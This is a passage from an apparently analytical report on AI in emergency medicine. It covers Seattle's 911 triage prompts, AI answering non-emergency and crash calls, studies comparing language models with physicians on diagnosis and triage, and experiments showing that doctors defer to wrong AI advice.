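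The trial's protocol also left out the option of asking again, after an alert, whether the patient was awake and breathing normally. Dispatchers could only ignore the alert or send the full response. Asking again takes a few seconds, so even a 3.4% chance of an arrest would probably justify it. In the 2019 study, dispatchers had much better odds of recognising an arrest if they had addressed whether the patient was conscious. Asking would not have solved the whole problem, though, since dispatchers had also addressed consciousness in 87% of the arrests that only the software recognised.

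### Seattle uses the software to send fewer ambulances

Michael Sayre, a co-author of both Danish studies, is medical director of the Seattle Fire Department, which signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. The department first used Corti's AI only to review completed calls, for example to check that dispatchers had asked the right questions. In December 2023 it began using the software during live calls for a different purpose.

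The *Seattle Times* article *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed that AI software listens to every medical call made in Seattle to 911, the US emergency number. If the software classifies a problem as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a remote consultation, order a car to a clinic or send an ambulance.

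The Copenhagen system alerted dispatchers to send more help, so a false alert could send an ambulance unnecessarily. Seattle's prompts suggest sending less help, so a wrong one can delay an ambulance for someone who urgently needs it. Rating a case as less urgent than it really is is called under-triage.

A prompt like this therefore needs strong evidence. If delaying help to a seriously ill caller is 50 times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance, a dispatcher should divert only callers who have less than about a 2% chance of urgently needing one. The Copenhagen results do not show whether Seattle's prompts meet that standard, because recognising a cardiac arrest is a different task from recognising that a caller can safely wait.

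The figures from Seattle measure how many calls were diverted to a nurse line. In a 2024 press release from Corti, Sayre credited the technology with a 50% increase in these diversions. The department told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32%. Neither figure shows whether the additional callers should have been sent there. The increase could come from prompts that correctly identified minor cases that used to get an ambulance, or from prompts that wrongly diverted callers who needed one.

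A useful evaluation would count how many diverted callers turned out to need an ambulance urgently, and how many got worse while they waited. It would also compare diverted callers with similar callers whom dispatchers did not divert. In May 2026 the department had no measures to share with the public on whether the AI was improving outcomes.

Dispatchers used the nurse line at different rates, and Sayre had hoped the prompts would make them more consistent. He said at a symposium in 2025 that they had not. He also said the work had shown that the system could function, and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. That seems premature without evidence about what happened to the callers it had already helped to divert.

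### What the dispatcher's final authority is worth

The Fire Department's main defence is that a person always decides. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, said that dispatchers have "ultimate authority" over each call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This is a real safeguard, because a dispatcher who hears that a caller is short of breath can send an ambulance regardless of the prompt.

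But the prompts do influence dispatchers' decisions if Sayre was right that they increased diversions. Dispatchers also have little chance to learn which prompts to distrust. In 2022 the city exempted ambulances ordered through the nurse line from its usual limits on arrival times and stopped tracking how long they took. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* quotes Fire Chief Harold Scoggins telling council members that these calls "are now out of our system".

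A dispatcher who wrongly diverts a caller may therefore never find out. Kahneman and Klein thought intuition deserved trust only after long practice with quick, clear feedback, and dispatchers do not seem to get that feedback here. The lack of feedback also makes the software harder to correct.

The best-known complaint about the nurse line predates the prompts. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, aged 71, called 911 and was transferred to the line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called back several times, but never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

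The live prompts began in December 2023, so they could not have caused Hogan's transfer, although an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) links the technology to a wrongful death lawsuit. Her case is relevant because the relaxed standards that allowed such a long wait still apply to the callers whom dispatchers now divert with the software's help.

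### How the city oversaw the system

The department did not tell callers that AI was analysing their calls. The city also never assessed the system under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The City Auditor did review the department's ordinary dispatch software, as *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) describes. That software recommends which vehicles to send, based on the reported problem and location. European Union law is stricter and classes AI that triages emergency calls as high-risk.

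The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of another article by Beekman, reports that a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the department in 2019 that using AI on medical calls could worsen bias. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but they "apparently went almost nowhere". Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

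Accents are a concern for any system that works from speech. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 describes automatic transcription in emergency services as a long-standing "nightmare example" for the linguist Emily Bender, because speech technology does not work equally well for everyone. Good average accuracy can hide these differences. When Blomberg and colleagues compared recognised and missed cardiac arrests in 2019, the factors they looked at included age, sex and the caller's relation to the patient, but not accent. Even if they had included it, a Danish result would reveal little about how the software handles the accents of callers in Seattle.

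When Beekman asked about the system for the June 2026 article, Mayor Katie Wilson's office said it was developing a public framework for the city's use of AI and would reassess uses the city had already approved. On 8 September the council's public safety committee questioned Scoggins and other fire officials, who said the University of Washington was evaluating the programme but gave no details.

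Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, wanted the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by the nurse line and to consider setting time limits. Scoggins replied that AMR would have to agree, because it had signed a new five-year contract in 2025. In early November, after the 2019 warning became public, experts called on Seattle to suspend the AI until the city had completed a public evaluation.

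Kettle's proposal would address the most basic problem, the lack of information about what happens to diverted callers. Dispatchers were always "in the loop", as another council member, Rob Saka, stressed that humans should be, but without that information neither they nor the council can tell whether the prompts are safe. Some other cities with nurse lines already track how long diverted callers wait and set time limits.

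### From advising dispatchers to answering calls

In Copenhagen and Seattle, a trained person speaks to every emergency caller, and most people in the profession seem to want that to continue. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 740 emergency communications professionals broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers. They thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

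The survey found that 42% of US emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only considering it, and many uses have nothing to do with triage. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites another survey, in which a quarter of the centres already using AI had it transcribe calls in real time. Only 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

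On non-emergency lines, however, software has started to replace the person who answers. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish 911 now using AI to field calls*, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, uses one system, CORA, to listen silently to emergency calls and help dispatchers keep track of vital details, and another, AVA, to help handle non-emergency calls, which have risen by 90% in five years. Kitsap County has also put an AI agent on its non-emergency line, and GeekWire reports a similar system in Washington's Tri-Cities area. In Massachusetts, the Westcomm regional dispatch centre planned to introduce one in phases, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

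This is attractive because many centres are short of staff, and a dispatcher who is handling a noise complaint cannot answer an emergency call. But some people call the non-emergency number with a real emergency, perhaps because they do not realise how serious it is.

If 500 of 100,000 calls to an automated non-emergency line were real emergencies and the AI agent recognised 95% of them, it would treat 25 emergencies as routine. When the Copenhagen model missed a cardiac arrest, a nurse or paramedic was still on the line and might recognise it. An automated line has no such backup unless a person checks the calls soon afterwards. The most important measure of its performance is therefore the share of emergencies it recognises, even though it is meant for other calls.

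New Orleans has gone further and lets AI answer some 911 calls, though far fewer than one widely shared report suggested. In August 2026 the *Shreveport Times* claimed in a headline that AI would answer the city's emergency calls "instead of a human", but it later corrected the story and apologised. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all 911 calls* (2026) reported that Karl Fasold, who heads the city's emergency communications agency, denied the claim.

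The real system handles only calls about vehicle crashes. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold explains that the AI takes a call only if every human call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. Fasold says the system has been in use for two years, while Government Technology reports that it began in 2023.

These limits make good use of prior knowledge. Many people call about the same crash, so a new call from the same spot is probably another report of it. The caller would otherwise have to wait for a person, so the AI does not replace an immediate human answer. The main danger is that someone nearby may be calling about something else, such as a heart attack in a house across the street. The AI therefore has to find out quickly whether the call is about the crash and, if it is not, move the caller to the front of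 the queue for a person.

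## AI diagnosis in the emergency department

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse usually has a few minutes to judge how soon a doctor should see them. The doctor then has to work out what may be wrong, which tests to order and whether to start treatment before the results come back. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can suggest a diagnosis from the same notes the doctor reads, and in a prominent comparison one model did better than doctors.

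### A model against two doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers, largely from Beth Israel and Harvard, divided each patient's record into three stages: triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

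At each stage, o1 and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) each read the available notes and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model. A list counted as a success if it contained the right diagnosis or a very close one. When asked to guess whether a list came from the model or a physician, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

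| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded in 51 cases and the physicians in 42 and 38. By admission, its lead had shrunk from nine cases to two over the better physician and from 13 to nine over the other. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

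These results strongly support at least consulting a model. The model tested was furthest ahead of the better physician at triage, when staff know least and decisions are most urgent. It also worked from notes as busy staff had written them. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, stressed this in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026): "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department."

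A second opinion is also easy to check. If the model names a disease that the doctor has overlooked, the doctor can often check for it with another question or a blood test. By the threshold rule, even a fairly unlikely suggestion is worth pursuing when it is easy to check.

### What the comparison left out

The two physicians specialised in internal medicine. Internists mostly see patients after the emergency department has assessed them, so they have less practice at diagnosing from a triage note than emergency physicians, who might have done better.

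Neither the physicians nor o1 saw the patients, so the physicians could not notice, as a doctor at the bedside can, that someone was grey, sweating or struggling to finish a sentence. The notes also contained other clinicians' judgements. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the triage data included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis and urgency score. The later stages included the treating doctors' reasoning. The study therefore measured how well o1 could build on clinicians' work, and o1 might do worse without it.

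The researchers selected only patients whom the hospital had admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. Emergency staff also have to recognise the many patients who can safely go home. A system that flagged serious illness in everyone could do well on this sample but lead to many unnecessary tests in an emergency department, which the study could not measure.

Diagnosing a patient is also different from deciding what to do first. Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 90% chance of a strained muscle and a 3% chance of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. If missing a tear is 100 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, the doctor should order the scan whenever the chance of a tear exceeds about 1%. A doctor who acted only on a model's answer of "strained muscle" would therefore be making a mistake, even though the answer is probably right.

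Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. Two of their other experiments are relevant to those decisions. In 18 teaching cases, an early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than doctors did. In five written cases about what to do next, it scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. The difference is large, but five cases cover very little of emergency medicine.

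Access to a model may do little to improve doctors' decisions, even when the model's advice is good. In the same five cases, doctors who could consult GPT-4, an older model, scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone. In six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%.

### What newer models add

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the *Science* results are for a model that is now two years old. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International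 Business Times UK, 2026) reports that it also chose tests with lower estimated costs.

Choosing tests is closer to a doctor's real work than reading a finished record. But Microsoft tested the system in a controlled simulation, on cases chosen for their complexity. Cases in an emergency department are often difficult because a common illness and a deadly one look the same for the first hour.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models on 29 standard cases. Models designed to reason at length, such as Grok 4, scored highest. All the models were weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms) and better at reaching a final diagnosis and managing the illness. Differential diagnosis is what a doctor needs most when a patient has just arrived, so a high overall score could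 exaggerate a model's value in an emergency. A model may still beat doctors even at this task, as o1 did.

### Sorting patients by urgency

A study from Vilnius University Hospital in Lithuania seems to contradict the *Science* results. Renata Jukneviciene presented it at the European Emergency Medicine Congress in 2025, and Healthcare in Europe's *Triaging patients* describes it. Six emergency doctors and 44 nurses sorted cases from 110 published reports into the five urgency levels of the Manchester Triage System. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-3.5 model, sorted the same cases.

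| | ChatGPT 3.5 | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 50.4% | 65.5% | 70.6% |
| Sensitivity to urgent cases | 58.3% | 73.8% | 83.0% |
| Share of cases rated most urgent | 29% | 9% | 9% |

ChatGPT did worse than trained staff overall, and it rated many more cases as needing immediate care. It was more accurate than the nurses in the most urgent category (27.3% against 9.3%), which Jukneviciene thought might make it useful for support. However, a system that puts 29% of cases in that category is likely to catch more of the real emergencies simply because it flags more patients. In a crowded department, the extra patients at the front of the queue would delay others.

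The two studies are compatible because they tested different models on different tasks against different people. GPT-3.5 is much older than o1, and Jukneviciene's team planned to repeat the work with newer models. Their Vilnius study was also small and, like the other study, used written cases, so staff could not examine anyone or measure vital signs. The Vilnius study is good evidence against letting GPT-3.5 perform triage alone, but weak evidence about current models.

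Language models have done better on a simpler task, picking the sicker of two emergency patients. In a study described by Healthcare Dive, a model that read both patients' histories picked correctly in 89% of pairs, about as often as a physician did on a subset. This figure is not comparable with the Vilnius accuracy scores, because guessing would be right half the time with two patients but only a fifth of the time with five urgency levels.

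In more recent tests, described by Alexander (2026) in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, although only one in each pair later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail in the record. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

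A model that reads only the notes can reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote them. If a label leads a nurse to take a patient less seriously and skews the model's assessment in the same way, their agreement should not reassure the doctor, because the same label influenced both.

### Advice during a resuscitation

A team treating a severely injured child may have only seconds to consider advice, while triage staff have minutes. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI support helps at that speed. They recruited 35 doctors and other senior clinicians from six US health systems. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care.

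Each participant worked through 12 simulated cases based on real patients at a children's hospital. A voice read out the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings, which took about 90 seconds. Participants had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, and had to finish within 30 seconds of the end of the report. They had one of three kinds of support:

- In three cases, they had no AI support.
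- In three cases, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones.
- In six cases, they had the same display, and at the end of the report it also showed the estimated risks and recommended for or against each treatment.

The researchers controlled the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong. They warned participants that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

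| Support | Accuracy of answers settled during the report | Accuracy of answers settled after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI. Information alone made no significant difference. But recommendations were not significantly better than information alone, so the experiment does not show that the recommendations caused the improvement.

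The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. The two AI displays were identical until the report ended, yet early answers were right 64% of the time with one and 55% with the other. Part of this difference arose because anyone who corrected an early mistake after seeing a recommendation was counted as having answered late. But participants changed only 15 wrong answers to right ones after a correct recommendation, which is too few to explain the whole difference, and some of it may be due to chance.

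Neither kind of support made people measurably slower. Mastrianni and colleagues were concerned about a trade-off between accuracy and time in choosing when to give the advice. Waiting for more information should make a recommendation more accurate, but the team may have already decided by the time it arrives.

In the experiment, the AI's recommendation often came too late. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing any examination findings, and they changed only 11% of their answers. In about a third of the decisions with recommendations, they had moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared. They left 51 wrong answers unchanged even after seeing a correct recommendation. Wrong recommendations led them to change only two answers to wrong ones.

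Anyone who had waited for every recommendation and copied it would have been right 75% of the time, more often than participants were with any kind of support. But participants did not know how accurate the system was, so they could not know that copying it would make them right more often. In an earlier survey of 19 doctors about the display's design, 17 wanted it to recommend treatments and only three wanted it to show how well the model performed. Without knowing the model's performance, doctors will find it hard to judge how much a recommendation should change their minds.

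Eighteen participants said they had considered the AI's recommendations, and several of these saw a recommendation that conflicted with their own decision as a reason to think again. Twelve ignored the recommendations, some because they thought the advice too crude for decisions that depend on many factors. One senior surgeon knew how colleagues had trained and trusted them for that reason, but knew nothing comparable about the AI.

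Participants also feared legal consequences and losing their team's trust if they overruled the system. A surgeon in training said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". A hospital could reduce these fears by telling staff how often the system is right and who is responsible when they reject its advice.

### What ambulance crews want, and when

Ambulance crews often have to act before any doctor sees the patient, with less equipment and help than hospital staff have. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US clinicians, who mostly wanted AI to take over tasks that compete for their attention. The researchers matched the suggestions to the stages of a call, partly using their own knowledge of the work.

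| Stage of the call | Help wanted |
|---|---|
| From dispatch to the hospital | Transcribe speech and record when each action happens |
| From first contact with the patient | Keep track of completed protocol steps and show the next one |
| During assessment and treatment, and on the way to hospital | Answer medical questions, interpret heart tracings, calculate doses and support diagnosis |
| At the hospital and afterwards | Help write the report |

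Many of these jobs leave the decision with the crew. A protocol prompt, for example, helps someone who already knows the steps but might skip one under pressure. It also suits crews who fall back on their training under stress better than a long conversation with a chatbot would. One technician did not want to talk to a patient "while staring at my phone".

Nineteen of the 25 worried that AI would be inaccurate or make things up, and 15 worried that it would add to their workload or distract them. Nine raised the risk that crews, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on it too much and lose skills. Nine also asked who would be liable for a mistake.

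Nineteen crew members also described the details they receive before arrival as unreliable, and one had been sent to cases of abdominal pain that turned out to be cardiac arrests. A model that gave advice during the drive would use the same unreliable details. Crews expect such errors and reassess the patient when they arrive, so the system should prompt them to do this before it recommends a treatment.

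### What a trial with real patients has to measure

Brodeur and colleagues called for prospective trials, which follow patients from the start while clinicians use the system. Even a large study of old records cannot replace such a trial. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, evaluated several models on 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital, but because the study was retrospective, it could not show whether nurses would have followed the models' advice.

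A useful trial would measure how soon the sickest patients received treatment, how many patients deteriorated while waiting, and how many returned seriously ill after a doctor had sent them home. It would also count unnecessary tests and admissions, and check whether other patients waited longer as a result. Finally, it would record what each clinician thought before seeing the advice and what they did afterwards, so that researchers could tell whether the advice had changed the decision.

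Such a trial has to be large. Suppose that 5% of arrivals are critically ill and that triage nurses rate 10% of those patients as less urgent than they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in this error rate from 10% to 7%, a trial would need about 1,350 critically ill patients, or about 27,000 arrivals, in each group.

The trial would need even more patients if it randomised whole shifts or departments. Randomising this way would be sensible, because doctors who see the advice for some patients may learn from it and treat their other patients differently, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have done. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of this general kind in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, so it is feasible even where resources are scarce.

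Small studies can still test whether a method is practical. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* describes a 2024 study in which 32 adults gave their medical history to ChatGPT while waiting for test results. Unlike the *Science* study, it enrolled consecutive walk-in patients, whether or not the hospital later admitted them. But even if a system made no dangerous mistakes in 32 patients, its true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about 9%.

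Hospitals have more experience with AI that is simpler than language models. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that the most common method was the random forest and that few systems used language models. A random forest combines many decision trees to predict a specific risk, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

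The most encouraging result from routine care comes from a triage tool. Nurses who used it identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster, according to *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved* (Xi, 2026), a summary of work by Taylor and colleagues. This evidence is more relevant to a hospital than o1's scores because it concerns nurses' decisions with the tool in use.

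Emergency doctors have also begun to use language models at work. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an early-stage evaluation of SHAKED, which combines several models, in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The pilot found that the hospital could integrate the system safely, but doctors' use of it declined steadily over four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes what is probably the same study and says doctors stopped clicking on an accurate tool because they were exhausted.

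Doctors may have ignored the advice because they were exhausted, or because it rarely contained anything new to them, in which case ignoring it was reasonable. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations in a trial by checking how often unopened advice would have corrected a mistake.

An evaluation of a diagnostic tool should count every patient, including those for whom the doctor never consulted the tool. If a tool prevents ten errors per 1,000 patients when doctors use it, but they use it for only a fifth of patients, it prevents about two per 1,000 overall. Showing the advice automatically would raise that figure, but it would also show tired doctors every false alarm.

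## Doctors given wrong AI advice: what expertise and training protect against

Doctors lose the benefit of a good AI tool if they ignore it, but its advice will sometimes be wrong. In the warehouse, the captain might recognise a wrong instruction because of twenty years of fighting fires, a course on how software goes wrong, or a drill in which the same monitor failed to sound. For doctors, the equivalents are expertise in the task, AI-literacy training, and practice with a system's actual failures. Expertise and practice both seem to help, within limits, but it is still unknown whether a general course on AI does.

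### Twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. The trial was led from Lahore and later published in *NEJM AI*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

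Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The recommendations were optional, and about 70% of each group read them, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which participants had received the errors. Under the marking scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

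Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

Those averages understate the effect because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. On the same assumption, physicians still chose the right top diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors, but their failure rate rose from about one in ten to nearly four in ten. It matters little here that GPT-4o is now an old model, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

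The trial shows that doctors with AI training are still vulnerable to wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

The trial also had no group without advice, so it did not measure whether wrong advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone. Physicians in the comparison group received correct recommendations, and that help may account for some of the gap.

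Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied with a different objection, that any wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning, whatever its source. (Adam Rodman also helped lead the *Science* comparison of o1 with physicians.) A misleading referral letter or a confident colleague might have lowered scores just as much. If so, "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect, since the term refers specifically to a tendency to accept a machine's output.

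Settling these questions would take several more groups.

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Trained and untrained doctors, both given the same wrong advice | Whether the course protects against errors |
| Trained and untrained doctors, both given correct advice | Whether the course also makes doctors reject good advice |
| Doctors given wrong advice and doctors given none | Whether wrong advice is worse than no advice |
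| The same wrong advice, attributed to an AI or to a senior colleague | Whether doctors defer to AI more than to people |

The second comparison matters because a course that taught doctors to distrust all AI advice would look excellent in a trial that counted only how often they accepted errors.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. The Lahore researchers planned for 50 physicians, enough to detect a difference of eight points between two groups. On the same assumptions, testing whether a course halves a 14-point loss would take about 260 physicians, because it compares one difference with another. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reported that adding accuracy cues to the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points, but all 72 of its physicians had AI training too.

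### What experience adds

The clearest estimate of how much expertise protects doctors from wrong AI advice comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

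| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would conclude that experience hardly mattered.

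Inexperienced readers disagreed with about 20% of the system's correct suggestions and corrected about 20% of its wrong ones. They may also have replaced some wrong suggestions with a different wrong rating, but on these numbers their disagreement was little guide to whether the system had made a mistake. Very experienced readers disagreed with about 18% of the correct suggestions and corrected about 46% of the wrong ones. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the last 40 mammograms. The percentages above imply scores of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and about 71% for the very experienced.

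The ten correct suggestions at the start gave everyone a reason to trust the system. Someone who begins with no idea how accurate a system is, and then sees it succeed ten times out of ten, should expect it to be right next time with probability

(10 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 92%.

The true figure for the remaining images was 70%, so some of the deference was a sensible response to an unrepresentative sample. A hospital could create the same problem by demonstrating a new system on easy cases. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, includes a graph in which reading times fell during the experiment. That fits growing trust, although people also get faster with practice.

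Only five radiologists in the mammography experiment were very experienced, with more than 15 years' practice on average, and experience cannot be assigned at random. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have done alone. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time, as this one was. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, compares the experiment with MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists in that trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with real AI support, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The mammography experiment is a good test of what happens when the advice is wrong, but it can't show much about whether using AI is worthwhile overall. Sánchez classes the evidence of harm from relying on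 AI as a "signal", meaning that it rests on single studies or on designs with important gaps.

Experience protected doctors more fully in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings with the AI and 18 without it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times.

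The false marks include arteries that widen where a branch leaves them and arteries that split in two, both of which can resemble an aneurysm. A specialist has probably seen many of these and so has a specific reason to reject the advice. This is the kind of knowledge Kahneman and Klein had in mind, in which a familiar cue has a stable meaning. The mammogram readers, by contrast, had to place an image on a graded scale, where a suggestion one step away from the truth may look reasonable.

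An AI system can also mislead doctors by failing to mark anything. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at those images. The absence of a mark seems to discourage readers from looking, which limits how much their expertise can help.

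Wrong recommendations did far less harm in the resuscitation experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues than they did among the radiologists. Clinicians in the resuscitation experiment had often settled on an answer before the advice appeared, while the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before deciding.

### Doctors without relevant knowledge

Medical training might also protect doctors more generally, by teaching them to revise a belief when patients' results contradict it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with an invented disease, so that no participant could know anything useful about it.

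In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels meant nothing. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug's effectiveness was

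70% − 20% = 50 percentage points

for everyone.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. About ten patients in the "low sensitivity" group didn't get a drug they would have received under the other label. With real patients, that would have meant about five fewer recoveries out of 30.

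In the second experiment, 118 physicians saw evidence that the drug had no effect and that the "highly sensitive" label was false. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug. The physicians still accepted the label and thought the drug worked, rating its effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest.

The physicians' own choices made that evidence harder to use. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw only three go untreated, too few for a useful comparison. Like the physician who spread typhoid while predicting it, they had influenced the outcomes they were learning from. Prompt feedback is therefore not always enough to expose a bad system. Someone may also have to act against the advice occasionally, which a doctor can rarely do in an emergency but which can be done safely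 in a trial.

Doctors may still be able to learn when an AI is mistaken. The physicians in these experiments had no medical history, examination or understanding of the disease, which a doctor in practice would use to question a label. Vinas and colleagues did not mention whether anyone had validated the system, and they thought participants probably assumed that someone had. They also recruited online and relied on people to report truthfully that they were doctors. Still, the experiments suggest that a medical degree gives little protection against wrong AI advice on matters outside the doctor's own knowledge.

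They also lend some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In an earlier version of the experiment, the same researchers tested ordinary internet users without describing the labels as an AI's, and found the same pattern. This suggests that a label can mislead people whether or not they think a machine produced it, though it is not a direct test because the participants also differed. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI in general and their views of this AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

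### Less time to think

The Lahore physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, which is longer than doctors usually have in an emergency. The evidence is mixed on whether people accept more bad advice when they are in a hurry.

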